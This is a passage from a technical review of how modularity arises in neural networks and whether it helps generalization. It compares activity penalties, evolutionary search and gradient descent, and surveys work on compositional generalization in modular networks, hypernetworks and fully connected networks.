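If the region is a quarter as wide as the whole range, so that L/d = 4, the formula gives 32 examples for two factors, 1,024 for four and about 524,000 for eight. These figures are rough because d depends on how sharply the functions bend, and noisy estimates require more examples. But a learner constrained in advance to make each output depend only on its own input would need about the same number of examples for any D, since every example supplies a point on each of the D curves.

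The penalty therefore makes a network prefer the modular solution once the data reveal it, but it doesn't tell the network where the divisions are. The advantages of modularity arrive equally late. When the researchers added multiplicative noise during testing, networks trained with the weighted-activity penalty made smaller errors than those trained with L2, but only if they had seen enough examples for the groups to form. (Tests that start from ready-made modules, which concern generalization, avoid the cost of finding them.)

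### Which combinations the data contain

Even very many examples may not separate two factors if some combinations of their values never occur. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) proved that if units cannot have negative activity and activity is penalized, the code with the lowest penalty gives each statistically independent factor its own units. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024), Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues worked out what happens when the factors are not independent.

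Their basic model has more units than variables and must reproduce every variable exactly. Each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant, and must never be negative. The best code that meets these conditions minimizes the sum of the average squared activity and a penalty on squared weights. The code is modular if every unit depends on at most one variable.

Whether mixing two variables in one unit reduces activity depends on the unit's constant, which must be large enough to raise the unit's lowest value to zero. A larger constant means more activity. Suppose separate units for the two variables would need constants b₁ and b₂. If both variables can be at their lowest at once, a unit that carries their sum needs b₁ + b₂. Since (b₁ + b₂)² is greater than b₁² + b₂², splitting the unit reduces activity unless a strong negative correlation cancels the reduction. If the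 two variables are never low together, a smaller constant is enough, and the mixed unit may use less activity than separate units.

For two variables s₁ and s₂ with an average of zero, the best code is modular if

[min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)]² + 2w₁w₂ · mean(s₁s₂) > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. Here "min" is the lowest value in the data, and each variable's sign is chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest.

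Two small data sets illustrate the condition. In the first, both variables are always −1 or 1. They have opposite values three quarters of the time, split evenly between (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and equal values otherwise, split evenly between (1, 1) and (−1, −1). In the second, the variables are never both high or both low. It consists of six equally common pairs: (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

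| | All extreme combinations occur | Both high and both low never occur |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lowest value of s₁ + s₂ | −2 | −1 |
| Average squared activity of one unit carrying s₁ + s₂ | 5 | 1.67 |
| Total for two units carrying s₁ and s₂ | 4 | 3.33 |
| Best code | Separate units | At least some mixed units |

The variables are equally correlated in both data sets, but the network gives each variable its own units only in the first. A single mixed unit cannot convey both variables. In the second data set, however, the network can reduce activity by moving a small part of both signals to a spare unit that carries their sum.

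In general, the variables separate if every combination of their extreme values occurs, although the inequality can still hold when a small corner of the data is missing. With three or more variables, checking them in pairs is not enough. For example, suppose the combinations (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) are equally common and no others occur. Each pair of variables takes all four possible combinations of values, but the three are never low together. Mixing them then takes less activity, because a unit that carries their sum has an average squared activity of 4, while three separate units have a total of 6.

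The theory assumes that units combine variables linearly. A ReLU network could avoid the constant by carrying the positive and negative halves of a signal in different units, so Dorrell and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks. One network received a nine-by-nine image with a single bright pixel and had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and the pixel's position within that region. With ReLU units and costs on weights and activity, its 25 hidden units divided into two groups, one for each answer. Removing one combination of answers from a corner of the data made no difference, but removing more produced mixed units. Removing combinations along the diagonals, or repeating some to make the answers correlated, caused much less mixing for the same amount of statistical dependence. Dorrell and colleagues measured what each unit responded to in these tests, but did not compute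 Q for the wiring.

Even when training penalizes activity, a modular task therefore produces modules only if the data contain the right combinations of the factors. The four-curve experiment met this condition because its inputs varied independently over their whole range. The retina task also met it because its 256 images pair every pattern on the left with every pattern on the right. In real-world data, some combinations may be impossible or missing, and the theory then predicts mixed units even if the task divides into separate parts.

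How often a combination of values must occur to keep variables separate depends on how heavily errors are penalised. In one simulation, a recurrent network had to report its own position and its distance and direction from a reward. Separate units held these two kinds of information as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards, and the two mixed only when every room used the same fixed places. But the basic theory requires perfect accuracy, so even the rarest example affects the result. Dorrell and colleagues relaxed this requirement for a data set with four corner combinations, one of which occurred 1 per cent of the time. The network separated the variables when the penalty on errors was high, but with a lower penalty it made errors on the rare combination and mixed the variables, which reduced its activity.

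## Why gradient descent and evolution might give different structure

In a 2005 study, switching goals made evolved networks modular, but it has had much less effect on ordinary gradient-trained networks. Evolution and gradient descent differ in several ways that could explain this. For example, the networks in an evolving population compete, and competition can favour networks that are easy to change.

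### Competition between lineages

Suppose the goal switches every 20 generations, as it did for Kashtan and Alon's logic circuits. A lineage that needs 3 generations to recover from a switch has full fitness for the other 17, while one that needs 65 doesn't recover before the next switch. Clune and colleagues measured these median recovery times, 3 generations with a connection cost and 65 without, when they replaced "L and R" with "L or R". Even if both lineages scored equally well before the switch, the quick one leaves more offspring afterwards and soon displaces the slow one, although the algorithm never measures adaptability.

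A single network trained by gradient descent has no competitors, so slow recovery after a goal change only makes training longer. Each update depends on the slope of the current loss at the current weights, not on how quickly the network could learn the next goal.

*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (Kashtan, Parter and colleagues, 2009) gives the best evidence that competition matters. In its simulations, populations of networks lived in different places and migrated between them. Each place had its own goal, but all the goals had the same subgoals. The networks became modular when local populations died out from time to time, but without extinctions they became highly adapted to their own places and were not modular. An extinction leaves an empty place, which a lineage that adapts quickly to a new goal can take over. Competition may not be enough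 by itself, however. According to Lorenz and colleagues, adapting quickly to a new place also depended heavily on recombining the genes of different networks, which had not been very important in earlier simulations by Kashtan's group.

### Two weights and a reversed goal

A very small network shows what gradient descent does when a goal changes. A signal passes through a weight v and then a weight s, so the network multiplies its input by sv. The weight v can stand for a detector, and s for the way the rest of the network uses it. Training has reached sv = 1, and then the goal changes to sv = −1. The loss is now ½(sv + 1)², and with very small steps gradient descent gives

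dv/dt = −(sv + 1)s

ds/dt = −(sv + 1)v.

Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by s makes their right-hand sides equal. The squares of the two weights therefore change at the same rate, so s² − v² keeps its initial value, which determines where training ends.

| Starting v | Starting s | Final v | Final s | What happens on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Both weights shrink and training stalls |
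| 1.11 | 0.9 | 1.11 | −0.9 | v dips to 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | v dips to 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 | s dips to 1.94 |

If the weights start out equal, they stay equal, so their product can never become negative. Both slopes vanish when the weights reach zero. A tiny initial difference lets the product become negative, but training still nearly erases the detector before rebuilding it. Starting from v = 1.001 and s = 0.999, v falls to 0.06 before s changes sign.

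With v = 2 and s = 0.5, gradient descent keeps the detector and reverses its use, as an engineer would. If the two values are swapped, it reverses the detector instead. The loss is the same in both cases, so the scale of the weights determines which part changes. *Get rich quick* (2024) derives exact solutions for another minimal model, in which the relative scales and learning rates of the layers determine how much the network's features change during training. The fast gates of Sandbrink and colleagues rely on the same kind of imbalance.

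A mutation could reach the new goal in one step by reversing the sign of either s or v. If other outputs with unchanged goals used the same detector, reversing v would make those outputs wrong, and selection would remove the mutation. Under gradient descent, errors in those outputs would also push v back towards its original value, so sharing a detector helps to protect it under either optimiser.

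### When mutation amounts to gradient descent

Random mutation alone does not make evolution different from gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a scheme that mutates a single network. At each step, the scheme adds a small random number with standard deviation σ to each weight. It keeps the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means stricter selection.

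For every small mutation that lowers the loss, an equally likely mutation in the opposite direction raises it by about the same amount. The program keeps the harmful one slightly less often. On average, this imbalance moves the weights by

−(βσ²/2) × (the slope of the loss)

at each step, which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Random noise comes on top. In simulations, the match also held for mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

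In the two-weight example, a network with small mutations would therefore tend to follow the same route as gradient descent. The result does not cover large jumps, populations or mutations that add and remove connections, and the experiments of 2005 and 2013 used populations whose mutations could rewire the networks. These are the places to look for a difference. (The swaps in brain-inspired modular training give gradient descent one kind of large jump.)

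### Goals with a common solution

In Kashtan and colleagues' linear model, switching goals works without a population because it makes the solution the goals share much easier to reach.

The first goal of the 2 × 2 case requires a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1, so the squared error in the first output depends only on this sum. The difference between the two entries affects only the connection cost, which has a small weight ε. The sum therefore settles at a rate of 4 + 2ε and the difference at a rate of 2ε, or 4.02 and 0.02 when ε = 0.01. The matrix quickly reaches the line of correct solutions, then moves along it towards the mixed solution (½, ½) about 200 times more slowly.

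The second goal requires a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1. If the goals alternate very quickly and get equal time, the average error is

½(a₁₁ + a₁₂ − 1)² + ½(a₁₁ − a₁₂ − 1)² = (a₁₁ − 1)² + a₁₂².

This is a round bowl with its lowest point at the modular solution (1, 0). Every direction now settles at a rate of 2 + 2ε, or 2.02, so the slow direction is now about 100 times faster. In larger matrices with N inputs, a fixed goal made of k examples leaves N − k slow directions. Switching goals removes them all if the goals together supply N independent examples.

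The matrix goes to the shared solution whether or not that solution is modular. Kashtan and colleagues point out that if two goals have a non-modular solution in common, switching between them leads quickly to that solution. If two goals have no common solution, the matrix ends up near the point where their solution sets are closest, which is usually poor for both. The same happens in the two-weight example, where alternating very quickly between sv = 1 and sv = −1 gives an average loss of ½(s²v² + 1), which is lowest when sv = 0. Starting from v = 2 and s = 0.5, s would shrink to zero, so the network would keep its detector but stop using it.

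Kashtan and colleagues also tried goals whose modular solutions differed slightly, which is closer to the retina task. The matrix became modular and then moved back and forth between the two solutions. It adapted well if each goal lasted long enough for it to get from one solution to the other, but not so long that it drifted towards a mixed solution. They interpret this as selection for rapid adaptation. In their equations, however, the matrix only follows the current slope, and no faster-adapting matrix replaces a slower one.

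### Fewer weights to search

Another argument for modularity is that it shrinks the search. If a new goal affects only one module, and that module has a tenth of the weights, the optimiser has only a tenth as many dimensions to search. For example, suppose two particular weights must change together, and each can move one step up or down. A network with 100 weights allows 19,800 such double changes, but a module with ten weights allows only 180.

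Neither optimiser limits its search to the module that has to change. Mutations can fall anywhere in the network, and gradient descent sends error signals back to the detectors as well as to the final unit, which is why v moved in the two-weight example although only s had to change. Gradient descent also gets all the slopes from one backward pass, so extra weights slow it less than they slow a random search. Its speed near a solution depends on how unequal the curvature of the loss is in different directions. Any claim about how this inequality grows with the size of a network, or how much a module would reduce it, is conjecture.

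Evolutionary theory gives the argument only partial support. Lorenz and colleagues review Orr's calculation that, on a smooth fitness landscape with a single peak, the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n as the number of traits n grows. Welch and Waxman later limited each mutation to the traits of one module, and the rate still fell as 1/n. Modularity sped up adaptation when only one trait was away from its best value, which resembles a goal switch that affects one module. But it could slow adaptation when all the traits were equally far off.

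Some non-modular networks may also be as close to a particular new goal as modular ones, or closer. This more basic flaw in the argument may explain why the replication of the retina experiment failed. In the retina task, for example, one unit could count how many halves show an object (0, 1 or 2). This unit combines the left and right signals, yet lowering the final threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 still turns "and" into "or". A network that keeps the two signals separate needs the same change, so this switch gives it no advantage.

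A network with separate signals for left and right would have an advantage over one that only counts objects if the new goal were to find an object on the left and none on the right. A single object gives a count of 1 on either side, so the count can't distinguish the two cases, but the network with separate signals only has to adjust its final unit. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, gene networks did not become more modular under alternating targets. They instead evolved to be sensitive to mutations, which is consistent with the idea that non-modular networks can also be easy to switch.

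### Mutations that multiply

Evolution can also produce modules without changing the goal or penalising connections. Most simulations mutate a weight by adding a random number to it. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) instead multiplied the weight by a random number, usually close to 1. They argue that this is more realistic for biology because mutations change the energy of molecular bonds by roughly additive amounts, and reaction rates depend exponentially on that energy.

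In the simplest test, two numbers had to add up to 1. Populations with additive mutations spread out along the line of solutions, while those with multiplicative mutations gathered near (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying a number close to zero hardly changes it, so a lineage that gets there tends to stay. A mutation rule that was equally likely to double or halve a number gave the same result, so the effect doesn't depend on a bias towards smaller numbers.

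Friedlander and colleagues then evolved two matrices whose product had to match a goal matrix, which amounts to a linear network with one hidden layer. When each output had to copy its own input, mutations that multiplied the matrix entries gave each signal its own hidden unit. Mutations that added to the entries produced equally accurate networks with dense, mixed connections, much like the rotated network that computes the same outputs as a modular one. When the goal had no modules, multiplicative mutations made the matrices sparse but not modular. With 3 × 3 matrices, 6 of the 18 entries across the two matrices went to almost zero.

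The effect also required fairly lenient selection. Under very strict selection, populations got stuck in non-modular solutions, because leaving a poor arrangement sometimes meant becoming temporarily less modular while a new connection grew and an old one shrank.

Gradient descent behaves differently on the two-number problem because it stops when it reaches the line. Starting from 0.02 and 0.04, it adds the same amount to both numbers and ends at 0.49 and 0.51. If its steps were proportional to each number, it would preserve their ratio and end at 0.33 and 0.67, which is not sparse either. The evolving populations keep wandering along the line after meeting the goal, which brings one of the numbers close to zero. Noise proportional to the size of each weight might have the same effect during gradient training, but this is conjecture. Multiplicative mutations can't explain the earlier results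 with switched goals, since those simulations used additive mutations wherever either kind was possible.

### Interference between tasks

When two tasks share a hidden unit, both send corrections to its incoming weights. If the unit's outgoing weights are w₁ and w₂, and the error signals at the two outputs are δ₁ and δ₂, the slope for an incoming weight is proportional to

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂.

If two tasks' gradients at a shared hidden unit have opposite signs, they partly cancel, and a correction that helps one task can harm the other. Separate hidden units would avoid this interference, but gradient descent does not create them for that reason. Its updates reduce the current error and do not depend on how fast the network will learn later.

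In *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, Bullinaria (2001) combined evolution with gradient descent so that learning speed did matter. The input was one of nine shapes in one of nine positions on a five-by-five grid, and the networks had to identify the shape and its position. Each network learned by gradient descent from random initial weights. Its genes set the learning rates and how many of its 18 hidden units connected to the shape outputs, the position outputs or both. In a population of 200, networks that learned well were more likely to survive and have offspring.

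When the networks learned by minimising squared error, evolution almost eliminated hidden units that served both tasks. When they minimised cross-entropy, another common loss function, evolution produced a completely non-modular design, and this population learned faster than the modular one. Bullinaria repeated the experiments with 36 hidden units. The cross-entropy result hardly changed, but the squared-error populations could now be modular, non-modular or mixed, and even a different random seed could change the outcome.

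The error signals may explain part of this. For an output y with target t, the signal is (y − t)y(1 − y) under squared error and y − t under cross-entropy. If an output is 0.99 and should be 0.1, the signal is 0.009 under squared error and 0.89 under cross-entropy. Squared error therefore corrects such an output very slowly, which could make interference more harmful, although Bullinaria's simulations do not isolate this cause. Today's classifiers and language models usually use cross-entropy, so the result gives little reason to expect interference to make them modular.

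### Rewarding adaptability through meta-learning

In Bullinaria's simulations, learning happens inside an outer search that depends on how well the learning goes. Meta-learning has the same structure but can use gradient descent for both parts. One version looks for initial weights θ that minimise

Σ L_g(θ − α∇L_g(θ)),

where L_g is the loss on goal g, ∇L_g is its slope, α is the step size and the sum runs over the goals. Each term is the loss after one step of learning, so the ease of change becomes part of what training optimises.

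In the two-weight example with α = 0.1, one step from v = s = 1 moves the product only from 1 to 0.64, while one step from v = 3.18 and s = 0.31 moves it from 1 to −1. Meta-learning would therefore favour the unequal weights, and so restores the reward for adaptability that ordinary training lacks. But the faster adaptation comes from changing the scale of the weights, without creating any modules, and swapping the two values would work equally well.

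*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) also places learning inside an evolutionary search and finds that evolved starting points speed up learning. But Bullinaria's non-modular population shows that faster learning is not evidence of modules. It is still a conjecture that meta-learning on many goals with shared parts would make a network's wiring modular.

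Designers can also build competition into a single system. Jacobs's *Modularity and Plasticity are Compatible* describes a mixture of experts, in which several small networks compete for each training example and the one with the best answer receives most of the correction. Different networks come to specialise in different tasks, which Jacobs compares to Darwinian evolution. But the network that best fits the current example may not be the one that would adapt best to a new goal. The designer also imposes the modularity by dividing the system into experts.

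### Evolved and trained networks with the same output

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared evolved and gradient-trained networks that draw the same picture. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A small network produced each image by turning the coordinates of every pixel into a colour. Visitors saw 15 images at a time, chose the parents of the next generation and could change direction whenever something interesting appeared.

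One lineage produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into layers, then trained a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent. The two pictures look identical, but the networks differ inside. In the evolved network, many hidden units produce symmetric patterns, and some single weights control a recognisable feature, such as how far the mouth opens. In the trained network, the patterns are irregular, and changing any weight distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues also examined the trained network's activity along different axes and found no hidden order.

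The choice of optimiser is probably not the main cause of this difference. A 2011 study used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with finished Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and the resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the open-ended search may matter more than the algorithm. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull, and later images inherited it. Kumar and colleagues also suspect that people can intuitively sense which images will lead to interesting descendants. If so, Picbreeder's visitors were favouring images that were easier to change later, although this is speculation about why they chose as they did.

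Some of the structure lies in the wiring. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of an evolved Picbreeder network, gave the remaining weights new random values and trained them by gradient descent. Some hidden units became symmetric again, but training never recovered the original solution, and the result was sensitive to the training settings. Gradient descent can therefore use a good pattern of connections even if it can't find one.

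A suitable penalty can make up for part of this. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activity, and penalised the first network for activity that the second could not reconstruct. With this penalty, a network trained by gradient descent drew a Picbreeder butterfly using much more regular hidden patterns, without open-ended search. Regular patterns are not the same as modules, though, and none of these comparisons established that the wiring had split into groups.

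Evolution and gradient descent can also produce different structures without open-ended search. In *Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks* (2025), simulated chemical networks trained by evolution and by gradient descent performed almost equally well, but their connections differed considerably. Connections also varied from run to run, so a comparison between optimisers needs many runs of each.

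### Broad minima

A minimum of the loss is broad if small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. One hypothesis is that modular solutions lie in broader minima than non-modular ones. If noisy gradient descent also tends to settle in broad minima, it would favour modules even without competition. Both claims are conjectures. Researchers who trained small networks on the retina task reported in 2022 that their modular solutions seemed to lie in broader minima, but they gave no figures.

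In the two-weight example, breadth and adaptability conflict. At a solution, the curvature of the loss in the steepest direction is s² + v². It is 2 when both weights have size 1, and 4.25 when their sizes are 2 and 0.5. The same quantity determines how fast the product responds to a new goal, because

d(sv)/dt = −(sv + 1)(s² + v²).

The broadest solution is therefore the slowest to adapt.

The breadth of a minimum does not separate modular from mixed solutions in linear networks either. Rotating the hidden units can turn a modular solution into a mixed one while preserving distances in weight space, so the loss surface has the same shape around both solutions and the minima are equally broad. This equivalence does not hold for ReLU units, so breadth could still separate the two kinds of solution in ordinary networks.

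Do and colleagues changed one weight at a time in their picture-drawing networks and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks pruned with three standard methods scored 0 on this test. Networks scored higher when Do and colleagues instead removed units that nearly duplicated others. The test measures whether the object is still recognizable, not how much the loss rises, so these scores don't show whether the networks are in broad minima. For example, changing a weight that only widens a skull's mouth can raise the loss considerably, but the weight passes the test because the picture still shows a skull.

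## Whether modularity improves generalization

Modular networks are supposed to be good at adaptation, compositional generalization and robustness, three abilities that are easy to confuse. On the retina task, adaptation means that a network trained on "L and R" needs little further training to learn "L or R". Compositional generalization means that a network trained on some pairings of left and right patterns answers correctly for pairings it has never seen. Robustness means that the answers stay correct when there is noise in the network or the inputs fall outside their usual range. A network can have one of these abilities without the others. Clune and colleagues' evolved networks adapted to a new goal within a few generations, but they gave wrong answers immediately after the switch.

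Most of the evidence that modularity improves generalization comes from networks whose modules were imposed by a designer. When those modules fit the task, the experiments show how much a good division of the network can help. If modules instead emerge in training, the method that produced them has usually also changed other properties of the network, such as its size or the scale of its weights, so any improvement in generalization may not be due to the modules.

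### Adapting to a related goal

The best-known evidence for emergent modules is still the adaptation test by Clune and colleagues, in which the more modular networks were also smaller. Chen and Murata trained image classifiers by gradient descent, and the one with the highest Q learned new categories more slowly than one with a much lower Q.

The results for imposed modules are better. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, trained recurrent networks on N-parity, a memory task. The network reads a string of zeros and ones and, after each digit, must report whether the last N digits contain an odd number of ones. Training started at N = 2 and moved to the next N whenever accuracy passed 98 per cent.

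The modular network gained a new module of 5 to 20 units for each N. Each new module started as a copy of the previous module and received that module's output, and training changed only the new module. The non-modular network had a fixed number of units, all connected to each other, and had to keep solving every earlier task while learning the new one. The researchers chose sizes that gave the two kinds of network about the same number of trainable weights at N = 30.

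The modular networks, except those with the smallest modules, mastered a new N in every pass through the training data and had reached N = 60 when training stopped. The non-modular networks levelled off much earlier. In a separate test, networks that had reached N = 10 were trained for ten more passes on a harder version with a larger N. Accuracy fell as the new N increased, but the modular networks always did better. This test measures adaptation, since both kinds of network trained on the new task. It included only three modular and four non-modular networks.

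The comparison also changes several things at once. The modular network grows as the task gets harder, keeps its old solutions frozen and passes each result to the next module, and any of these could explain part of its advantage. Another experiment suggests that the connections between modules matter most. Hamidi and colleagues used modules of five units, froze the connections inside each module after the first task and trained only the connections between modules. The network still reached an N of about 15, while non-modular networks stopped at about 10. When they froze the connections between modules instead, the network failed from N = 3 onwards.

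### Combinations missing from the training data

Qian and colleagues, whose weighted-activity penalty can produce modules during training, tested compositional generalization with modules that they imposed. The networks had to learn functions of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)],

where ψ₁ and ψ₂ each transform one input and χ transforms their sum. The modular network processed the two inputs in separate channels before combining them. A fully connected network had the same number of units and layers. A third network, the bottleneck network, had the same shape as the modular one except that its first hidden layer mixed the inputs.

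In the first test, the function was a bell-shaped hill with its peak at (0, 0):

f(x₁, x₂) = exp[−2(x₁² + x₂²)].

The two inputs had the same sign at every training point, so the training points filled two opposite quarters of a disc. The test points came from the other two quarters, where the signs differ. Training therefore included positive and negative values of each input, but not the combinations of signs used in testing.

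The modular network's error was nearly the same on the held-out quarters as on the training quarters. The fully connected and bottleneck networks did much worse on the held-out quarters. When the researchers varied the size of the training region, these two networks approached the right function only when the region covered almost all the inputs. Each of the modular network's two channels had learned a square, apart from a scale factor and a constant, so the network had found the component functions as well as the right outputs. The modular network also generalized better on randomly generated waves with scattered held-out patches.

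Fully connected networks can represent the same solution by setting the connections between the channels to zero. But many solutions that mix the inputs also fit the training data, and these can behave differently on unseen combinations. Imposing separate channels rules out the mixed solutions in advance.

Even with separate channels, two or three of the 20 modular networks in the hill experiment learned a wrong decomposition. In the simplest form of this decomposition, each channel outputs x² for a positive input and −x² for a negative one, and the last stage ignores the sign of the sum.

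| Inputs | Sum in the correct solution | Sum in the wrong solution | Correct output | Output of the wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), in training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| (−0.5, −0.5), in training | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, −0.5), held out | 0.5 | 0 | 0.37 | 1 |

The wrong solution fits the training data perfectly but puts a ridge through the held-out quarters. Which solution a network finds depends on its initial weights and the training algorithm. When the researchers averaged errors for training regions of different sizes, they left out the five highest and five lowest in each set of 20, so the averages don't show how badly the worst networks failed.

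Designers also can't assume that a network will use its modules as they intended. In another experiment, four separate channels led into three shared, fully connected layers, which could in principle have done all the computation. When the channels had only one layer, some of the computation moved into the shared layers. With two or more layers per channel, each channel computed its own function, even if the shared part was deeper.

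### How many examples modular networks need

*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that, on tasks with a modular structure, non-modular networks need exponentially more training examples as the number of independent dimensions in the input grows. The number of examples that modular networks need does not depend on the number of dimensions.

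A simple count shows how this is possible. Suppose a learner has to know a function at m points along each of D dimensions. Without any knowledge of the function's structure, it has to learn

m^D

separate values. If the function is a sum of K parts that each depend on only b known dimensions, there are at most

K · m^b

values to learn. With m = 10, D = 8, K = 4 and b = 2, the first number is 100 million and the second is 400. Adding an irrelevant dimension multiplies the first number by ten and leaves the second unchanged. (The theory of Boopathy and colleagues concerns neural networks rather than tables of values, but the contrast is similar.)

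The smaller number assumes that each module receives the right dimensions. Boopathy and colleagues developed a learning rule for modular networks to exploit the theoretical advantage. It improved generalization on high-dimensional modular tasks, both for inputs like those in training and for inputs outside that range.

Data efficiency is therefore a much better argument for imposing modules than for waiting for them to emerge. Even with the weighted-activity penalty, modules appeared only after exponentially many examples. A network that discovers the division from a single task has already used most of the examples that the division could have saved, though it can still benefit if it reuses the modules on other tasks.

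### Modules that do not specialise

Designers can also build in the modules but let training determine what each one does. *Modular Networks* (2018) describes a method that learns which modules to use for each input. The modules improved generalization in language modelling, but in image classification they raised accuracy only on the training images.

In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) examined the problem by training about 20,000 models on artificial data. Each example had a label identifying the rule for computing the answer. In the simplest case, the answer was a weighted sum of two numbers, and each rule had its own pair of weights. There were 2 to 32 rules, and the modular models had one module per rule. The experiments covered three kinds of network, several model sizes, and both numerical and yes-or-no answers.

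| Model | What sets each module's contribution | Share of experiments in which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | There is only one network | 10.8% |
| Modular | Training, from the numbers and the rule label | 7.3% |
| Modular-op | Training, from the rule label only | 20.5% |
| GT-Modular | The designers, who assign one module to each rule | 61.4% |

The fully specialised model, GT-Modular, did best in most experiments, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. With only a few rules, the monolithic model often did as well or better. The ordinary modular model beat the monolithic one 59.6 per cent of the time, often by a small margin. Building in modules therefore helped much less than building them in and also specifying how the network should use them.

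Mittal and colleagues traced this to two failures in training. The first, collapse, happens when some modules go unused. With R equally common rules, they measured it as

1 − R · (share of the work done by the least-used module),

which is 0 if all modules do equal work and 1 if one of them does nothing. In one trained system with four rules, one module never became active while another handled two rules, so the score was 1.

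The second failure, poor specialisation, can occur even when all the modules are in use. If a program picked modules at random, it would use them all equally, but none would specialise in a rule. Both failures worsened as the number of rules increased. Choosing modules by the rule label alone reduced collapse, but specialisation improved only slightly and remained far from perfect.

Gradient descent did not reliably find the useful division, even with the right number of modules and an explicit label for every rule. Limited data can't explain this failure, because every training step used new examples. Mittal and colleagues conclude that modular systems need further constraints, such as a penalty for using modules unequally.

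### When training recovers parts that can be combined

Under some conditions, a modular network can find the right parts without labels. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, used a teacher network, whose parts the researchers knew, to generate data for a student network. The teacher stored several tables of weights, Θ₁, Θ₂ and so on, and built a new network for each task by adding some of them together:

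W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + …

Most of the numbers z were zero, so each task used only a few weight tables. The student had the same kind of architecture, a hypernetwork, which generates the weights of another network, but it received only examples of each task, not z. The modules here are weight tables that can all affect the same units, not separate groups of units.

Schug and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, a student that fits the training tasks perfectly recovers the teacher's modules if three conditions hold:

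1. Every module appears in at least one training task.
2. No group of modules appears only in isolation from the rest.
3. The student does not have too much spare capacity compared with the teacher.

The second condition is the least obvious. Suppose training combines modules 1 and 2, and modules 3 and 4, but never a module from one pair with a module from the other. The student could store the first pair with two interchangeable hidden units in one order, and the second pair with those units in the opposite order. It would still solve every training task, because the order of the units doesn't matter within a task. But adding modules 1 and 3 would give the wrong result, because it would combine weights that belong to different units.

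Training on only some combinations of modules can meet the first two conditions. Twenty modules can form 190 pairs, but a chain of 19 pairs (1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on) includes every module and links them all. The third condition prevents memorisation, since a student with more modules than training tasks could use a separate module for each task and learn nothing about what the tasks share.

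The student recovers the modules only up to a linear transformation, so it might store Θ₁ + Θ₂ and Θ₁ − Θ₂ instead of Θ₁ and Θ₂. It can still generate every combination, so compositional generalization doesn't require each stored part to match one part of the problem. In experiments with limited data, modular students that met the conditions solved new combinations, while two common non-modular designs did not. The result also held for agents that had to act on new combinations of preferences or goals.

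A hypernetwork also needs suitable training data. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that reads a few examples of a transformation, such as mirroring a row of coloured cells, and generates a small network to perform it. The generated networks worked nearly as well on new examples of the same transformation. When a task combined two transformations that the hypernetwork had learned separately, almost no answers were entirely correct. One likely reason is that the hypernetwork was not trained to link them. This is much like the second condition of Schug and colleagues, although their theory covers sums of weight tables, not transformations carried out in sequence.

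### Ordinary networks that generalise to new combinations

Later results show that imposed modules are not necessary either. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) used the same kind of teacher but trained ordinary fully connected networks. They gave each network the input and a description of the task, then tested it on tasks held out of training.

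Performance on held-out tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew and, given enough data, as the networks got larger. The improvement with size is surprising because larger networks can also memorize more. The number of training tasks needed for good generalization grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a fully connected network can approximate such a teacher with a maximum error of ε using a number of neurons on the order of

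1/√ε + M,

where M is the number of modules. Memorising every combination would take exponentially many neurons, so the general solution becomes much cheaper by comparison as modules are added. The proof shows that this solution exists, but not that gradient descent will find it.

The form of the task description mattered little if the network was large enough. These results are for tasks that combined up to three of 16 modules. The R² score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

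| How the network learns which task to do | Task's parts read from the description | Task's parts read from the third hidden layer | Performance on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of modules and their strengths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| An instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A scrambled, nonlinear code | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| A few worked examples | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

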